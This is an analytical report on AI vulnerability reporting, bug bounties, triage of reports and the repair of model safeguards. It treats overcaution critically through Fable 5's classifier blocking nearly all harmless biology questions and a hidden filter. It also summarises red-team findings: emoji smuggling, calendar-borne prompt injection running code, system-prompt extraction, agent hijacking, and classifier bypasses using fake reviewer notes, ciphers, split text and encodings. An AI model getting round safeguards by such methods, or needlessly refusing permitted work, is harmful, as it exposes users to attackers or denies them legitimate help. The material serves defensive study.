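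FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026), published in January, reports that Gemini was still vulnerable to a related technique that hides instructions in an emoji. The technique also worked on Grok at the second attempt, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant. The OECD monitor's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) labels the original flaw an incident, partly because attackers could exploit it, but that shows only that it is a vulnerability.

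In February 2026, Anthropic turned down a report of a flaw with a much more serious consequence. The security firm LayerX had found it in Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Claude to programs on a user's computer. If a user asked Claude to check the calendar and take care of recent events, instructions in a malicious event could make Claude run an attacker's code on the computer. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10 and said it affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 users.

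Anthropic said that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The company argued that a victim would have to install the tools on purpose and allow them to run without asking, and that users should be as careful with them as with any third-party software. Roy Paz of LayerX replied that AI tools are useful only if people give them deep access, and that providers then deny responsibility when something goes wrong. LayerX also argues in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that calendar data should never reach a tool that can run code unless the user explicitly consents.

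LayerX and Anthropic were partly answering different questions. Under CVSS guidance, scorers assume that the victim has the vulnerable configuration, so a score of 10 describes how bad the attack is for someone with those tools and permissions. It doesn't measure how many people have them or who is responsible for the risk, which were Anthropic's concerns. LayerX also didn't count the user's request to Claude as user interaction, but counting it would lower the score only to 9.6, which is still Critical. Anthropic had an argument about scope, but it doesn't make the flaw less severe. Few users who let an assistant read their calendar would realise that this also gives anyone who can send them an invitation a way to run code.

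Microsoft had a better case for dismissing four reports about Copilot from the engineer John Russell. He had extracted the system prompt, uploaded forbidden types of file by disguising them as text, and run commands in the isolated environment that Copilot uses for code. According to TecnetOne's *Copilot and Prompt Injection*, Microsoft replied that these behaviours affected only the user's own session and gave no access to anyone else's data. Russell pointed out that Claude rejected the same inputs, so language models can avoid the behaviour. His comparison suggests that Microsoft could block the inputs, but not that anyone would be safer if it did. Blocking prompt extraction would make people safer if the system prompt contained a password or other secret, but Microsoft's table excludes prompt extraction in every case.

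### Narrow or broad scope

Narrow rules make good use of limited staff because testers know in advance what will earn money and engineers receive problems they can repair. In the first year of its AI bounty, Google received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led its product teams to make a change. The rate was similar in Google's wider bounty programme, though the AI bounty's rules excluded jailbreaks. If Google had paid for every jailbreak, it would have faced the same problem as the DEF CON judges, who stopped paying $50 for them after one day.

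Narrow eligibility rules leave some harms uncovered. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts only flaws that an attacker can abuse, and Microsoft's Copilot bounty accepts only flaws that affect security. Neither rule covers a problem like the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 after users complained, which involved no attacker and no stolen data. Both rules would also exclude a medical model that is less accurate for one racial group.

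Rejecting a report doesn't always save the developer work. FireTail, LayerX and Russell all published their findings after the developers rejected them, and the developers then had to defend themselves in the press. The published findings also gave attackers information about flaws that the developers had no plans to repair.

With a form that accepts every kind of flaw, like the one from Longpre and colleagues, testers don't have to guess which team is responsible, but somebody still has to read reports that may not lead to any repair. Google took a smaller step in 2024, when it said it would offer grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks and find ways to classify their effects and recognise duplicates. Such grants can help researchers learn about a class of flaw without Google promising to pay for each example.

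A developer could pay for only a short list of flaws and still record the others, send each to a named team, and tell the reporter whether anyone intends to act. Under such a system, Google could have told FireTail that the invitation was not a security bug and still passed it to the Gemini team as an easy fix.

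## Handling a growing volume of reports

Before a developer can send a report to the right team, someone has to check whether the flaw is real. This step has become a bottleneck because anyone can now ask a language model to look for flaws in a product and write up the results, but checking the claims still takes a skilled person half an hour or more. Most of the evidence for this comes from bug bounties for conventional software, since figures from AI developers are scarce.

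### The surge in software reports

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the project's bounty began in 2019 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for which it paid reporters over $100,000. In earlier years more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. The project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive for made-up reports.

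Security teams received many invalid reports before the surge in AI-generated ones. On an earlier page for bug hunters, Google wrote that about 90% of submissions through its form had little or no practical significance for security. At curl, only about 20% of submissions in mid-2025 were obviously AI-written, although Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too.

The surge also reached curl before comparable projects such as Ruby and Node, whose report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year, according to HackerOne's data. It spread to others in 2026, and in *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026), Tony Lee, HackerOne's vice-president of operations, dates the change to February. HackerOne's report volume in the third quarter was 22% higher than in the second and 130% higher than a year earlier. Elastic, which makes search and security software, received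 over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to *Agents vs. agents* (Kakavas, 2026).

Some programmes stopped taking reports. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) explains that HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, because the recipients couldn't keep up. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty programme. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes Google's explanation that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were not valid.

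At curl, by contrast, the quality of reports recovered within months. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), published in April, says that 15% to 16% of reports were again confirmed as vulnerabilities, with about twice as many reports coming in as in 2025. Ending the bounty may have helped, but maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they saw the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement.

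In a later post, *The pressure*, Stenberg describes receiving more than one report a day. The reports were typically long, detailed and of higher quality than ever before, but they took up almost all his time, and his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

Equivalent figures for AI developers' own programmes are hard to find. Google counted just over 140 reports in the first year of its AI bounty, but that figure dates from 2024, before the surge. SecurityWeek reported that Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products by October 2025. That total and OpenAI's count of 409 rewarded vulnerabilities both leave out the reports that staff had to reject.

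HackerOne's figures cover AI flaws across all its customers. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague says that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose 222%, while the number of programmes accepting them doubled in two years. If both figures cover the same period, each programme received about 60% more valid reports on average. This figure, too, excludes invalid reports, so it can't show whether AI developers face the same ratio of valid to invalid reports as curl did.

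### The cost of each valid report

The time a team spends to find one valid report is:

hours per valid report = hours per report ÷ share of reports that are valid

Kakavas puts the time to check a typical report at 30 to 60 minutes. At 45 minutes per report, a team spends 0.75 ÷ 0.15 = 5 hours checking for each valid report when 15% are valid, and 0.75 ÷ 0.05 = 15 hours when 5% are valid. Repairs take additional time.

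Other teams need longer for each report. Nitu writes in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* that one report could take two or three hours at the software company Splunk. At curl, three or four people each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report. Some of them had only about three hours a week for the project, so one bad report could use up all of a volunteer's time for that week.

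The average also obscures wide variation among bad reports, since staff can close obvious nonsense in minutes but may need hours to disprove a detailed and plausible report. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that clear writing used to be a rough sign of careful work. A language model can now give any claim the same polish. In May 2026, Stenberg received a report from a scan of curl's code by Anthropic's Mythos model, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, his team concluded that only one was real.

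Even when a smaller share of reports is invalid, the work of checking them can increase if total volume grows faster. *Needle problem?* (2026), by Bugcrowd founder Casey Ellis, relays figures from a talk about Microsoft's queue. Microsoft was receiving around 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem didn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. At 10,000 reports a month, 24% is 2,400 reports, which take at least 2,400 hours to check, or full-time work for about 15 engineers. At a tenth of the volume and an hour per report, the peak rate would have taken about 420 hours a month.

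### Limiting who can report, and how much

*Reputation scores* use a reporter's record to predict the quality of their next report. HackerOne lowers a reporter's score when a programme closes their report as not applicable, and it uses reporters' records to decide which reports its analysts see first. Stenberg found the penalty ineffective against newcomers, who could open another account. Relying heavily on past scores also leaves reports from capable beginners until last. Farley, who won two of the larger awards at DEF CON, was fairly new to language models and would have had no record in the field.

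*Identity checks* make it harder for reporters to escape a bad record by opening a new account. Between July and September 2026, HackerOne began requiring them for anyone submitting to a bounty programme. The checks conflict with anonymous reporting, but HackerOne kept its other programmes open to everyone.

*Quotas* cap the number of reports one person can have open. Apple introduced a cap in response to AI-generated claims. A researcher who reaches it has to wait 30 days, though Apple says anyone can request a higher limit. Sims, in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, relays the Financial Times's account of Bynario, a seven-person security firm that reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it found more than 50 in three weeks with ChatGPT's help, and the cap blocked its first attempts to report five of them.

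One of the five let a person with limited screen-sharing access to a Mac take full control of it. Bynario estimated its black-market value at up to $200,000. A quota counts every report from the same person equally, so it most restricts the researchers who find the most. A cap that rises with each valid report would be less harmful, although a new researcher with several serious findings would still have to wait.

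A *deposit* is a fee that the reporter gets back if the report is valid. With a $500 bounty and a $30 deposit, someone sending unchecked AI output with a 5% chance of being right would win an average of $25 per report (0.05 × $500) and lose an average of $28.50 (0.95 × $30), for a net loss of $3.50. A careful researcher with a 60% chance of being right would still gain an average of $288 per report.

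Stenberg decided against charging reporters a refundable deposit because handling international payments and refunds would create work, and the charge would deter some people with real findings. A deposit would be especially awkward for AI flaws, because honest testers and developers often disagree about what is in scope. FireTail, for example, might have lost its deposit for reporting the Gemini invitation attack, even though the attack worked.

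Programmes can also cut their rewards. Google's Chrome browser programme reduced its base payment for memory-safety bugs to $500, and researchers complained that some rewards were now a tenth of what they had been, according to SecurityWeek. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, argues in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that this is basic economics, since bounties paid for time and skill that AI has made cheaper. But full-time bounty hunters, who choose projects that pay, may go elsewhere.

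Ellis accepts limits on submissions as a stopgap but thinks they are the wrong long-term answer. A vulnerability is a risk no matter who finds it, and turning the finder away leaves it in the product. He would rather improve reporters' tools and training and fix the triage process.

### Checking reports by machine

*Duplicate detection* compares a new report with earlier ones. This matters more now because many people run similar AI tools on the same code and find the same bugs. Lee says that duplication rates are particularly high in HackerOne's programmes with open-source code in scope. Reports of the same bug may be worded differently, so software can suggest a match but a person still has to confirm it. Splunk counts two reports as duplicates only if there is proof that they share a root cause and affect the same operation.

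Searching old reports will miss some duplicates because, as Ding and colleagues warn, maintainers often repair flaws without announcing them. A language model trained on the code's history can present one of these repaired flaws as a new discovery, and no public record will show that it was already fixed. Running the claimed attack on the current version would reveal the mistake.

In *automatic reproduction*, software sets up a copy of the product, follows the reporter's steps and checks for the claimed effect. The check works best when it doesn't depend on a language model's opinion. XBOW, an AI system that looks for vulnerabilities, reported 285 of them on HackerOne and topped its US leaderboard. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* credits XBOW's success to conventional programs that verified each finding. Chrome's programme now asks for short reports containing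 little more than a *reproducer*, a file or script that triggers the bug.

### Elastic's AI triage system

Elastic has published one of the more detailed accounts of *AI triage*, in which a language model does the first assessment. HackerOne's own AI screens the reports first. Anthropic's Claude then analyses the remaining ones in eight stages:

1. It summarises the claim.
2. It judges whether the behaviour is a security problem or a normal feature.
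3. It assesses how realistic an attack would be.
4. It checks that the product and version are in scope.
5. It calculates a CVSS severity score.
6. It decides whether software could reproduce the flaw.
7. It recommends reproducing the flaw, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it or asking for more information.
8. It looks for errors in its own reasoning.

Kakavas considers the third stage the most important. In it, Claude has to identify a realistic attacker, check whether the attacker already has equivalent access, and note whether the attack needs unusual settings. Anthropic made much the same argument about unusual settings when it turned down LayerX's report.

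Claude also receives rules specific to Elastic's products. For instance, several features fetch data from other servers by design, so this behavior counts as a flaw only if an attacker bypasses a control. The rules also include the share of past reports that Elastic accepted in each category. According to Kakavas, adding these rates improved accuracy more than any other change.

A second, separate run of Claude then reviews the result. It assesses the original report before it sees the first analysis. This guards against accepting a reporter's dramatic description without checking it, a mistake people also make. Early versions of the system made it in more than 30% of analyses. If the two runs fundamentally disagree, the report goes to an engineer.

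When Claude recommends reproduction, a separate temporary machine runs the reporter's steps, without internet access by default, and shuts down within 30 minutes. Reproduction confirms about half the flaws it tests. The results go into an internal comment, and an engineer makes the final decision on every report. The average cost is about $2, not counting the engineer's time.

Elastic tested the system on 764 old reports whose outcomes it knew, and the recommendations agreed with its engineers' decisions 85% of the time. That figure is less informative than it looks because Elastic rejects most reports. If it had rejected 80% of these, a program that rejected everything would have agreed 80% of the time. The engineers may also have made mistakes, which the test would count as correct decisions.

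*Precision*, the share of reports the system recommended accepting that engineers had also accepted, is more useful. Five rounds of adjustments raised it from 52% to 68% on a sample of 300 reports, so about a third of the recommended acceptances were still wrong. Kakavas gives no figure for the share of valid reports that the system rejects, but he says it was too sceptical about one common type of web vulnerability until Elastic adjusted it.

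Elastic refined the rules on its full archive of more than 3,300 reports, and Kakavas does not say whether it kept the 764 test reports separate. If it didn't, the system may be less accurate on new reports. The system has been handling live reports since the summer of 2026, and Kakavas says its accuracy on those is the number that matters.

### The valid reports a filter rejects

The danger of automatic rejection is easiest to see with assumed numbers. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive and 50 are valid. A filter keeps 90% of the valid reports and rejects 85% of the invalid ones:

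valid reports passed = 0.90 × 50 = 45

invalid reports passed = 0.15 × 950 = 142.5

Engineers now have about 188 reports to read instead of 1,000. At 45 minutes each, reading them takes about 141 hours instead of 750. The share of valid reports rises from 5% to 24%, but the filter also rejects five reports of real flaws.

Whether that is a good trade depends on which five valid reports the filter rejects. If they are a random selection, most will probably be minor, and another tester may report the same flaws later. But a filter that relies on past decisions is likely to do worst on reports unlike any the team has accepted before. If 45 of the valid reports describe familiar flaws and five describe new kinds, the filter could keep 90% of the valid reports and still reject every one about a new kind of flaw, which the developer had the least chance of finding itself.

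Checking a sample of the rejected reports can reveal valid ones that were wrongly rejected, but these are rare. With five among about 812 rejections, engineers who reread 100 at random would spend 75 hours and still find none about half the time. It might be better to reread the rejected reports that least resemble earlier ones.

Ellis explains that Bugcrowd designed its queues to prioritize not losing valid reports over almost everything else. Investigating an invalid report wastes an hour, while rejecting a valid one leaves the flaw in place and may discourage the researcher from reporting again. That design worked when plausible but false reports were rare.

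HackerOne now accepts more of this risk than Elastic does. Its AI agents process nearly half of all reports and close clear cases of spam, duplicates and other invalid claims without a person's approval. The company says the agents match or beat its analysts' accuracy on these simpler decisions. If the researcher comments on a closed report, a person reviews it. This protects researchers who persist, but a first-time reporter may give up, and someone mass-producing reports with AI can produce comments just as easily.

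Splunk's system instead requires positive proof to reject a report, such as documentation showing that the behaviour is intended. If the proof is missing, the case stays open for a person to review. This should lose fewer valid reports but leave more work for the staff.

### Extra problems with AI flaws

These tools suit conventional software better than model behaviour. Two reports of an ordinary bug are duplicates if they lead to the same faulty code, but jailbreaks usually can't be traced to particular lines of code. A tester could write one jailbreak and have a language model reword it 100 times. If the developer's software missed the resemblance, checking all 100 versions at 45 minutes each would take 75 hours. The similarity measures used to group competition attacks would catch many of the copies, but a loose threshold could also group different flaws together and hide a new one.

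One way to identify duplicate reports is to repair the first flaw and then retry the other attacks. Developers can group those that no longer work in one case file. This doesn't prove that the attacks had the same cause, since a broad filter can block unrelated attacks. It is also a poor basis for payment because testers would have to wait for the repair to learn whether their reports were new.

The model may also have changed by the time someone checks a report. Suppose an attack works in 12 of 20 runs on Monday, the developer adjusts the model on Wednesday, and an engineer gets no successes in ten runs on Friday. If the true rate were still 60%, ten straight failures would happen only about once in 10,000 times. The engineer can be fairly sure that the attack no longer works as described, but can't tell whether the tester was wrong or the update stopped it. With conventional software, the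 engineer could install the old version and find out. With an online AI product, only the developer can restore the old version, and only if it has kept the old model, filters and settings.

Long queues make this worse, because the product is more likely to change the longer a report waits. A developer could reduce the problem by automatically rerunning the reported prompts as soon as a report arrives and saving the results for the reviewer. The reruns would also quickly show whether the attack met a threshold such as OpenAI's 50%.

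AI triage is also open to manipulation, because any bug report could contain hidden instructions telling the triage model to raise the severity or approve a payment. Kakavas considers this the most likely attack on Elastic's system. Elastic limits the damage by not letting the model reply to reporters or change a case. However, reports about prompt injection include such instructions as evidence, so a developer can't discard every report that contains them. If the developer triages these reports with the same model the instructions were written to attack, a genuine report could also distort its own assessment.

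## How developers repair what is reported

After an engineer confirms a flaw, the developer must choose which part of the product to change. The developer can retrain the model, or change the filters around it, the software that connects it to other systems, the treatment of users' accounts, or the documentation. The choice affects how soon the repair arrives, how many attacks it stops, and how many harmless requests the product refuses afterwards.

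### Seven kinds of repair

| Repair | Usual speed | What it stops | Cost in wrongly refused requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed documentation | Hours to days | No attacks, but it warns people who read it | None |
| New filter rule | Hours to days | One attack and close copies of it | Low, if the rule is narrow |
| Retrained classifier | Weeks | A class of requests, if the training examples cover it well | Often high at first |
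| Further training of the model | Weeks to months | Possibly a whole class, in every product that uses the model | Can be high, because the model may also refuse similar harmless requests |
| Redesigned product or narrower permissions | A day for a software bug, months for a new design | A whole class, if the attack depends on what the developer removed | Few refusals, but users lose features or have to approve more actions |
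| Action against accounts | Minutes to days after detection | One attacker, until that person opens another account | None directly, though the developer may ban innocent users |
| Delay or withdrawal | At once | Every attack through the developer's own service | Every request |

These speeds are rough, and a difficult flaw can take far longer to repair, like the one in Copilot that took eight months. Changing the documentation is the weakest repair because it leaves the flawed behaviour in the product, as happened when Ai2 added warnings to OLMo's model card.

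A *filter rule* looks for a fixed feature of a request, such as a known piece of text. Engineers can write one quickly, but an attacker may get past it by rewording the request. A *classifier* learns from examples, so it can recognise new requests that resemble the dangerous ones in its training data. For the same reason, it blocks some harmless requests that look similar.

Further training builds the refusal into the model itself. This matters most for open-weight models, because people who run their own copies can leave out the developer's filters and don't need an account. One such model is Beam, which the company Reflection released in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in Reflection's own tests Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Gray Swan and Irregular tested it before release, and the outside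 testing included a public bounty for prompt injection. If someone finds a new flaw, Reflection can train a better version, but it can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

Narrower permissions can block an attack even if it goes undetected. If an email assistant can read messages but can't send them, hidden instructions to forward private mail will fail however the attacker words them. The restriction also prevents the assistant from sending mail for its owner.

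### The one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent

The fastest well-documented repair followed CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, according to a later update to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access helped the CAISI team learn how the parts of the system fitted together, and that the team later attacked the released product. The team found two conventional software vulnerabilities, but at first the product's other protections seemed to make both useless to an attacker. CyberScoop attributes this initial judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.

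After further analysis, CAISI got past the protections by combining the two vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack, in which text that the agent reads changes what it does. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. It reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

An engineer triaging either vulnerability on its own might reasonably have closed the report, since nobody could yet exploit it. The danger became clear only because the same team understood both conventional software and AI agents, and kept working on flaws it had nearly dismissed.

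The repair was probably quick because part of the chain was ordinary code. An attack that needs several steps fails if any one of them fails, so OpenAI could stop this one without making the agent immune to hijacking in general. The fix probably caused few extra refusals, though OpenAI gives no figure. It also doesn't say which steps it changed or whether CAISI tried the attack again. A retest would have taken only a few attempts, because the attack had worked so often.

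### Successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers

Model safeguards took much longer to repair. Anthropic protects its models with *Constitutional Classifiers*, which it trains from written rules about what to allow and block. CAISI and the UK AISI tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and kept finding weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists five kinds of finding, some of which led to deeper repairs than others.

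In the simplest case, testers could get harmful text past an early classifier by adding a false note claiming, for example, that a person had already reviewed it. Anthropic patched this. Testers also disguised requests with ciphers and substituted characters, so Anthropic improved its detection of disguised harmful content. Other attacks split harmful text into pieces that looked innocent in a longer context, and Anthropic made targeted changes to its filters in response.

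Another universal jailbreak encoded whole harmful exchanges in a form that Anthropic's standard detection missed. Anthropic chose to restructure its safeguards to address the underlying class of vulnerability instead of teaching the classifier to recognise that one encoding. Changing how the system examines an exchange can block many encodings at once, whereas a patch for one would have left testers free to try others. Anthropic doesn't describe the new structure, how long it took to build, or its effect on harmless requests, so outsiders can't compare its drawbacks with those of a patch.

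The last finding came from a system the institutes built to improve attacks automatically. It turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one over many rounds. Anthropic was still using the result to improve its safeguards when it published the account in September 2025.

### Repeated tests of OpenAI's biology safeguards

The UK AISI began a similar exercise with OpenAI in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks that got past the safeguards against biological misuse. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. OpenAI sometimes built special configurations for the next round, based on the institute's findings from the previous round.

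The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI's engineers responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how the system enforced policy or training a classifier further on its weak points. Testing the whole product was especially useful because the institute found settings that let someone put harmful material into the system, or get it out, without triggering moderation. Further classifier training would not have solved that, because the classifier had no opportunity to block the material.

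Testing of ChatGPT Agent found seven universal exploits, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI reports that the UK AISI considered the full moderation system substantially stronger by the end of testing. Developing a universal attack was still possible, but it took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. An ordinary user who triggered that many flags would probably lose their account before finishing the attack.

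That conclusion depends on account enforcement, which OpenAI had switched off for the institute. An invented example shows how much difference enforcement can make. Suppose an attack succeeds in 1% of attempts, a successful attempt goes unnoticed, and each failed attempt carries a 10% risk of a ban. The chance of succeeding before a ban is:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 9%

Bans prevent an attacker from retrying on the same account until the attack works, but an attacker who can open ten accounts still has a 62% chance of success on at least one. Bans therefore work much better if the developer can also recognise a banned person who returns.

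Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks, and it acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the requirement has hurt its relations with customers.

### What a broad classifier costs

Even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose a service receives 1 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

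dangerous requests blocked = 0.99 × 100 = 99

harmless requests blocked = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

About 99% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong.

Anthropic deliberately accepted errors of this kind. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the *safety margin*. The margin also makes minor jailbreaks less dangerous, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic considers the Amazon researchers' bypass a minor jailbreak of this type. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. In the month before launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number working on the problem.

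The boundary for biology was so broad that the classifier blocked almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched. Users who asked one got an answer from a less capable model, a switch that Anthropic calls a *fallback*. This is less restrictive than a refusal, but people asking about their lab results or biology homework still lost access to the model they had chosen. Anthropic justified the decision by saying that it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

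Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the repair, released in August, about two months after launch. The team rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then prepared new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked dangerous material. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 still hands over questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

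In the invented example, an 85% cut would reduce the number of harmless requests blocked from 9,999 to about 1,500. But a developer can achieve such a reduction by setting the classifier to block less. To show that the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, the developer also has to report how many dangerous requests it misses, and Anthropic does not publish that figure.

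A filter can also do harm by being hidden. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard that limited help with developing frontier language models. Many AI researchers objected, and the company told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off and would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers to meet new threats. Making a filter visible doesn't reduce its errors, but people can't report a wrong decision they don't know about.

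A repair that prevents misuse can also make a model harder for outside testers to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Withdrawing a model stops all attacks on it, including undiscovered ones, but also stops every legitimate use. OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025 caused comparatively little disruption because the company could return users to the previous version. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was far more disruptive.

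Judging by Anthropic's later account, the Amazon researchers' report appears to have prompted the government's order. On the day of the order, however, the company said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic then identified a report that it believed was behind the order. Its accounts are therefore only second-hand evidence of the government's reasons.

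Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so the same standard would stop all new releases across the industry. This is a good argument against withdrawing a model over any jailbreak at all, but it doesn't settle what to do about one that gives attackers substantial new help. The two sides seem to have disagreed about whether this one did. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations on June 26 and Fable 5 to the public on July 1, after 19 days.

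The company has since proposed a way to match the response to the danger, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what other available tools can do.
- *Breadth* is the number of different harmful tasks that the same technique unlocks.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little skill and effort an attack requires.
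- *Discoverability* is how easily someone could find or obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher on the third, because it essentially meant asking the model to examine code and fix the flaws. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. The proposal allows for a rushed, imperfect first repair, with a better one to follow. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

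### Turning a report into a lasting test

A repair can fail in ways that nobody notices, or disappear when the developer trains the next model. Developers can guard against both by turning each accepted report into a test that they run again. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes the cycle as testing, then fixes, then more testing before a decision about release. For a single flaw, the full procedure has five steps:

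1. Reproduce the flaw on the affected version and record how often it occurs.
2. Write variants that change the wording, the language, the task or the setting, and set some of them aside.
3. Repair the flaw, using only the original report and the remaining variants.
4. Retest on the variants that the repair team has not seen, and on harmless requests that resemble them.
5. Keep the whole set and run it on every later version and model.

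The second step is easy to skip, but skipping it can make a poor repair look excellent. Suppose the makers of Larder, the imaginary cooking assistant, collect 100 recipes that give quantities in words. They use 60 to retrain it and set aside 40 with expressions that don't occur in the others, such as "a dozen" or "a couple". Afterwards, Larder gets only one of the 60 wrong, but it fails on 12 of the 40 unseen recipes, or 30% (95% confidence interval about 18% to 45%). That is better than the 70% it failed in the original test, but Larder has learned the examples much better than the general skill.

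OpenAI did something like this with the UK AISI's findings. It used a set of universal jailbreaks from the institute both to improve its monitoring system and to measure the system's performance. OpenAI doesn't say whether it held back any of the jailbreaks for the measurement. If it used the same ones for both, the results show that those attacks now fail but provide little evidence about others.

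The size of the retest matters too. Anthropic says that its new Fable 5 classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. To support a claim like that with 95% confidence, a developer that sees no failures needs *n* tests, where:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 299

A single failure would raise the number of tests required. The tests also need to use many different prompts. Anthropic doesn't publish the number or variety of its tests. It says CAISI's retest found the safeguards extremely strong, but gives no figures. Anthropic has promised to share later safeguards with the government so officials can test those independently too.

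A stored test set has to be maintained and protected. Once the repair team has examined the hidden variants to diagnose a failure, those variants are no longer unseen, and somebody has to write new ones. An old attack may also fail on a new model only because its wording suited the previous one. A collection of attacks that once worked is useful to criminals, so the developer has to protect it, as the organisers of the agent competitions did by keeping most of their attacks private.

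Passing such a test is still weak evidence about other situations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results vary more when testers move from a single model to a whole system, and still more with several agents. A repair that works in a chat window may therefore need retesting in an agent that reads email and runs code.

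### When attackers adapt to the repair

Real attackers change their methods in response to a repair, which a stored set of attacks can't do. The best evidence on how repairs hold up comes from the government institutes, whose testers adapted to each new version. They kept finding ways past Anthropic's classifiers after earlier repairs, and some of their later attacks were designed specifically against Anthropic's defences. Their automated system adapted without a person devising each change. On this evidence, a repair that works against known attacks can't be expected to stop a skilled tester who studies it.

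The repairs were still worth making. At OpenAI, the later attacks took more expertise and set off more alarms than the earlier ones, and many attackers have less skill and patience than a government team. The useful comparison is between the time and risk an attack involves before and after the repair, but neither developer published one. The institutes' results also don't show how an attacker without their access would have fared.

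Agents that read outside material are particularly hard to repair in this way. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*, OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams on the web and says it will probably never solve the problem completely. Anthropic thinks no model can be fully robust against jailbreaks. If both are right, developers can't rely on filters and training alone, and limiting what an agent can do becomes more important.

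### What government testers had that the public lacks

Much of the institutes' success came from non-public access. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model, where it was easier to see what worked, and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. Testers could also use the unprotected versions to see what a fully harmful answer looked like and judge how much of that content a jailbreak extracted.

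Testers also saw the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a rewording came closer to success and keep the changes that helped. A member of the public sees only that a request failed. Anthropic gave the institutes descriptions of its safeguards, lists of known vulnerabilities and detailed content rules, which let them concentrate on likely weak points.

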